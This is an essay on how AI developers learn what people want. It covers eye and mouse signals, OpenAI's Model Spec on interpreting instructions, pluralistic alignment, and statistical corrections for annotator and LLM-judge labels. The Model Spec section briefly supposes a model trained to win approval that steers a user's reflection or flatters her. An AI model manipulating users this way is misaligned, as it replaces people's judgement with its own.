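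### Watching instead of asking

Some developers hope to avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of report by observing what people do. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs up or thumbs down, but everyone who reads a reply moves their eyes, and most people move a mouse.

Chang and colleagues paid 59 people to ask chatbots about subjects they had chosen, such as topics from Wikipedia they had heard of but didn't know well. With their consent, a website recorded their mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, two models answered side by side and the person said which reply was better.

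A program given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and eye data raised accuracy to 64%. The mouse data helped more than the eye data, partly because people have to scroll through long replies. Chang and colleagues then trained eight language models on the predicted preferences, and the models' replies improved nearly three times as much as they did with predictions from a text-only program.

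The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues used all of their data to pick the 50 most useful features before splitting it to test the program, so the test cases influenced the choice. They don't report what the accuracy would have been if they had picked the features without the test cases. The participants also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and label the replies as they went, so they may have read more carefully than people normally do.

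Attention is also a poor guide to value. People linger over a reply because they like it, because it confuses them or because it makes them angry. If a company trained a chatbot to hold people's gaze, it might get something like a social media feed, and users would find it harder to object because they wouldn't know their gaze was being used for training. Behavioural signals are attractive because they don't depend on introspection or politeness. But at best they show what someone wants now, and they contain almost no information about the flatmate.

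### How OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. It treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what they value, so the user's own words normally come first.

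Those words have limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A new subsection of the spec covers how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to infer what someone wants.

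Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the change as asking the model to grasp what people want rather than obey them word for word. This omits an equally important restriction. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, or aiming for immediate approval, which fails people in situations they didn't foresee. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's own.

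OpenAI says the model, which the Spec now calls GPT, should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. It can mention these considerations, but it shouldn't guess what the user would conclude and then act as if the user had already concluded it. One example is a person who might regret sending an angry e-mail.

For the student, this would mean GPT could write the message and suggest waiting until morning, or offer to help her move to the afternoon group. It shouldn't quietly write something gentler and present it as what she asked for. If she still wanted the angry version, she could have it, as long as it stayed within OpenAI's limits.

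This seems a sensible way to handle reflection. Nobody can yet report what the student would endorse tomorrow, so GPT raises the question and leaves the answer to her. The weakness is that GPT chooses which considerations to raise. A model that had learned to win approval could steer her reflection towards whatever she would thank it for, and so partly shape her considered view.

The Spec also has a rule against flattery. Users can ask GPT to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take that side just because it predicts they would like to hear it. So OpenAI doesn't want GPT to use everything it can infer about someone's preferences, even when the inference is correct.

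Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases. The angry e-mail may be one of them, since most people have regretted sending something in anger. A harder case would be a student who had thought calmly for a month and wanted to end the friendship for reasons that GPT found petty. Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects, which might harm people outside the conversation, among others.

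The Spec sets out aims that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet. To train them to meet those aims, someone or something has to judge whether a reply was faithful to what the user intended. Unless OpenAI asks the users, the judge will be an outsider working from written instructions, and will have the difficulty of guessing what a stranger wanted.

### Serving people who disagree

So far the conflict has been between one user and one flatmate, but a chatbot serves millions of people with incompatible values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating this variety as noise around a single right answer. They describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks whether adults have a duty to look after their elderly parents:

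- An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
- A "steerably pluralistic" model answers from whichever perspective the user chooses, such as a Confucian or a libertarian one.
- A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer about as often as people in some population would give it.

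All three require first-person reports from many different people, since a few raters can't supply the same range. Sorensen and colleagues also present early evidence that standard alignment training makes the spread of models' answers less like the spread of people's answers.

The Overton version requires somebody to decide which views are "reasonable", which again gives an outside judge a great deal of power. The distributional version suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice. If 30% of a population thought that the student should humiliate her flatmate, the model would recommend it to three in ten of the people who asked.

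Steerable models avoid both problems by letting each user choose, but this may narrow the range of views people hear. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and divide them further, and argue for limits on personalisation.

An individual's preferences are also hard to infer from a short history. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people rewarded longer replies. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates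 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.02, so they could not tell which people had this preference.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more basic criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think preferences are the wrong thing to learn, whether from one person or many, because a preference doesn't reveal the values behind it. The student might prefer the angry message because she wants to hurt someone or because she thinks friends should be honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

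This proposal would give the flatmate a say in what a good assistant may write about her, which she lacks in most training data. It also explains why a good assistant might refuse to flatter someone who enjoys flattery. But the people negotiating would still have to report what they valued, knowing that their answers would become a rule. Someone who mildly disliked blunt messages would have a reason to say she couldn't bear them.

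## How can author reports and outside judgments be combined?

When a dataset keeps authors' and outsiders' labels in separate fields, a researcher can compare them and use one kind to correct the other.

### Two fields, two predictions

WRIME, a collection of 43,200 Japanese social media posts, is one such dataset. The writer of each post and three readers rated it for eight emotions on a scale from 0 to 3. *Performance Evaluation of Emotion Classification in Japanese Using RoBERTa and DeBERTa* (2025) describes the writers' ratings as "subjective" and the readers' as "objective". These names are poor choices because a reader's guess about a writer's emotions is hardly more objective than the writer's own report. "Author" and "reader" would be clearer, and further fields could record the wording of the question, when the author answered it and what the readers could see.

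A researcher who has both author reports and outside judgments can train one program to predict what authors mean and another to predict what readers understand. The second program needs a stated audience, because an author's friends will get jokes that strangers miss. Bagdon and colleagues asked authors who each post was for and what context a reader would need. Researchers could use such answers to recruit suitable readers, though Bagdon and colleagues recruited theirs from the general population.

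Let *a* be the predicted probability that the author was being sarcastic, and *r* the probability that a reader will think so. If the reader has no clues beyond those the programs used, the chance of a misunderstanding is:

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r

For a draft with *a* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.2, the chance that author and reader disagree is 0.68, which is high enough to warrant a warning. Subtracting one prediction from the other would miss some risky drafts. If both are 0.5, for example, the difference is zero, but author and reader will disagree half the time.

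Once the student has labelled her draft, nobody needs to predict what she meant. If she ticks "sarcastic" and the second program predicts that only 20% of her followers will notice the sarcasm, the platform could tell her before she posts. She could then add a clue or post the draft as it is.

Another approach is to train a program on the mismatches between writers' and readers' ratings. In *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents*, Nakagawa, Kitada and Iyatomi did this for anger in WRIME. They counted a post as "hidden anger" if the writer's rating was at least two points above the readers'. One writer had tried to order a hamburger at McDonald's, heard that there weren't any, and bought a cheeseburger in disbelief. The writer rated their anger at 2, and all three readers rated it at 0.

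The program found 314 of the 493 hidden-anger posts in the test data, or 64%. Nakagawa and colleagues don't report how many other posts it flagged, but its AUC was 0.772, meaning that it ranked a random hidden-anger post above a random other post 77% of the time. If its errors followed a typical pattern, it would also have flagged about a quarter of the other posts, producing roughly 2,000 false alarms. Only about one warning in seven would then be right, and people would soon ignore them. First asking writers whether they were angry would remove most of the false alarms.

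### Asking at the moment of writing

Ma and colleagues asked chatbot users about their messages right after they sent them. A small language model checked each message for topics the company wanted to know about. If it found enough of them, a pop-up asked four questions that the user could answer with one click or one word. Users had to wait five seconds before answering, to encourage them to read the questions.

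In October and November 2025, the system processed 928,078 messages and displayed 54,977 pop-ups. Users answered 84.3% of the questions, a high rate for a survey. But only about 6% of messages led to a pop-up, so the answers don't represent everything people typed.

| Who labels | Reported cost per label | Time per label | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | $0.08 | 10 seconds | Payment to the user |
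| **Crowd worker** | $0.17 | 18 seconds | $5 for 30 questions |
| **Expert** | $0.19 | 34 seconds | An assumed $20 an hour, as the experts were unpaid volunteers |

The outsiders' costs are for one annotator per text, so the usual three would cost about $0.50 or $0.57. The $0.08 excludes the cost of running a chatbot with 22,000 users, checking all their messages and generating the questions. A company that already has a chatbot could realistically expect to pay that price, but a university department would also have to pay to build one.

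Payment attracts spam, as this company found. Privacy is a harder problem, because a program has to read every message to decide whether to ask about it. Users had agreed to data analysis when they signed up, and they could ignore the questions. But someone who hides her anger from readers reveals it to the company when she labels her post, and this company used the answers to choose advertisements. Ma and colleagues filtered out sensitive topics, which protects users but leaves little data on how people write about those topics.

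Researchers who don't run a platform can ask people to donate old posts or write new ones, but the two methods produce different texts. Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Donate or Create?*, compared them using posts about six emotions. When people submitted their five most recent posts with pictures, joy was the strongest emotion in 79% of them and fear in 2%. Asking for a particular emotion gave a more even mix. Posts written for the study were 26% longer than donated posts and more often about typical causes of the emotion. The people willing to write new posts also differed demographically from those willing to donate old ones.

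Programs trained on the newly written posts worked well on the genuine, donated ones, but testing them on newly written posts gave an unrealistic estimate of their performance. A researcher on a small budget could therefore train on newly written posts and save the donated ones for testing.

### What "none of these" means

Ma and colleagues argue that "none of these" can mean different things when an author and an annotator choose it. If a pop-up asks a student whether her post expresses joy, anger or sadness, and she picks "none of these", she probably felt something that isn't on the list, such as amusement. An annotator who picks it may only mean that he can't tell.

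Researchers should treat the answer "none of these" differently depending on who gave it. An author's answer is evidence against joy, anger and sadness, and a program can learn from it, while an annotator's is closer to a missing label. If many authors choose "none of these", the list needs more options, but if many annotators do, they probably need more context.

Separate answers for "none of these fits" and "I can't tell" would be better. Li and colleagues gave annotators an "unrecognizable" option for the second case. Authors also need an "I'd rather not say" option, because without it, those who were angry but want to keep that private will choose "none of these fits".

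### Correcting a total

Because author labels are scarce and outside labels are plentiful, a researcher can use a small set of texts with both to correct the total for a much larger set that only outsiders have labelled. Annotators flag a post as sarcastic either because it is and they noticed, or because it isn't and they made a mistake:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

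The false positive rate is the share of sincere posts that annotators flag. Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose annotators flag 2,000 of 10,000 posts, and their error rates are the ones from iSarcasm, with a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.134:

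true rate = (0.20 − 0.134) / (0.70 − 0.134) = 0.117

About 12% of the posts were sarcastic, although 20% were flagged. The formula doesn't identify which posts were sarcastic. At these error rates, only about 820 of the 2,000 flagged posts would be sarcastic, along with about 350 of the 8,000 unflagged posts.

The estimate is also imprecise, because Oprea and Magdy measured the error rates on only 459 tweets. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range of about 5% to 17% for the true rate. Having annotators label another 10,000 posts would hardly narrow this range, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the error rates.

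### When error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that annotators make errors at the same rates on the new posts as on the old ones. In Riloff's hashtag data, recall was 0.415 and the false positive rate was 0.026. With those figures, the same observed 20% would give a very different answer:

true rate = (0.20 − 0.026) / (0.415 − 0.026) = 0.447

A researcher who borrowed error rates from the wrong dataset could report 12% when the truth was 45%.

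Comparing groups of texts is especially risky. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments for toxicity and compared its labels with the majority view of crowd raters. Haiku tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The raters' labels showed it falling by 0.12 points.

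The standard correction more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level. It subtracts the same false positive rate at every depth, which leaves the rise unchanged, and then divides by recall minus the false positive rate, which was about 0.46 here.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even more misleading case, in which a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's.

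Fiedler recommends checking recall minus the false positive rate separately for each group before correcting anything. If the figure is close to zero, the correction is unstable, and if it differs between groups, the groups shouldn't share error rates. Someone comparing sarcasm among teenagers and pensioners would therefore need author labels from both groups.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method avoids borrowed error rates by asking a random sample of the authors whose posts are under study. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The "predictions" can come from any program, and here they are the outsiders' labels. For an average, the estimate is:

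average outside label for all posts + average of (author label − outside label) in the sample

Suppose outsiders flag 20% of 10,000 posts as sarcastic, and a researcher picks 500 of the posts at random and asks their authors. Outsiders had flagged 20.8% of this sample, while authors report that 12.4% of it was sarcastic. The estimate for all 10,000 posts is 20 + (12.4 − 20.8), or 11.6%. This is lower than 12.4% because the method adjusts for the sample having a slightly higher share of flagged posts than the full set.

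Just replacing the outsiders' labels with the authors' wherever both exist would be a mistake. That would fix 5% of the posts and leave the errors in the rest, so the overall error rate would fall only from 20% to about 19.6%.

Prediction-powered inference can also estimate trends and differences between groups. But Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that it isn't always more precise than ignoring the outside labels. Their formula for its precision can be applied to the sarcasm example, using the iSarcasm error rates:

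| Method, with 500 author labels | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| **Author labels alone** | ±2.8 points |
| **Prediction-powered inference** | ±3.4 points |
| **The same, with less weight on outside labels** | ±2.5 points |

Annotators this inaccurate add more noise than information unless the researcher gives their labels less weight. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight from the data. Here the weight is about 0.36, and the 10,000 outside labels add about as much information as 130 extra author labels. That is a small gain for so much labeling, although more accurate annotators would add more.

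*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs. Researchers can also ask some authors more often than others, provided they know each author's chance of being asked and no chance is zero. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a related method called design-based supervised learning then gives valid results however biased the outside labels are. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies this idea by collecting more human labels from the groups whose answers a language model predicts worst. The pop-ups in Ma and colleagues' study appeared when a model classified a message as relevant, so they don't provide a random sample. A platform could fix this by also showing some pop-ups at random.

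Even a random sample of authors is of limited use if those who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 120 of 1,000 authors were being sarcastic, and 30% of them reply, compared with 60% of the others. The replies would come from 36 sarcastic authors and 528 sincere ones, giving an estimated sarcasm rate of 6.4% instead of the true 12%. Prediction-powered inference would raise the estimate only to 9.6%. Song and colleagues warn that all the methods they compare are biased when people's likelihood of replying depends on what they would say.

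The older correction does better here. It uses recall measured on sarcastic posts and the false positive rate measured on sincere ones, so it would recover the 12% even though sarcastic authors replied less often. But this works only if posts by authors who reply are as easy to interpret as posts by those who don't. That may not be true, since people who write very dry jokes may also be more likely to ignore pop-ups.

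When no authors can be reached, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) gives a method for combining several imperfect labels. The method assumes that labellers' errors are independent given the true label and the recorded features of the text and task. This assumption fails if, for example, every reader takes a dry joke literally for a reason those features don't capture.

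### Bringing outsiders closer to authors

Correcting a total doesn't help a chatbot respond to one person, so outsiders' individual labels need to improve too. In the study by Li and colleagues, matching annotators to authors by age, gender and race raised F1 by only 0.04, and giving language models the same details hardly helped. Collecting such personal information is hard to justify for so small a benefit.

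Knowing what happened to the author helped more, raising F1 by about 0.09 for Bagdon and colleagues' models. But the texts' authors supplied that information, and a researcher who can ask them what happened could have asked them for the label instead.

Extra context can also fail to fix an outside annotator's bias. When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, the false rise in toxicity among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. It helped more to identify what was misleading the model. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise across all comments.

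A clarifying question gets the missing fact from the author. Ma and colleagues' system did something similar, asking users about whatever its models predicted with the least confidence. The answer options always included the model's own guess, which is risky because people often accept an answer they are given. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how much one clarifying question would help an outsider. They found a small benefit from a user's earlier answers, but that is a poor guide to how much a clarifying question would help, because those answers were often about something else.

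Asking authors about the facts may work better than asking them for a label. Asking a student "Are you enjoying your morning classes?" avoids the word "sarcastic", which people use in different ways. If she says no, an annotator can infer two labels from her answer, that she was being sarcastic and that she dislikes the classes.

Whether to ask an author what they meant depends on how much a misreading would cost. If there is a 30% chance of misreading someone and a question costs $0.08, asking is worthwhile when a misreading would cost more than about $0.27 (0.08 / 0.30), assuming the answer settles the matter. By that standard, a chatbot should nearly always check what a user means before helping them send an angry message to a flatmate. It should rarely interrupt a joke about lectures to ask, especially since the $0.08 doesn't include the annoyance of being asked.
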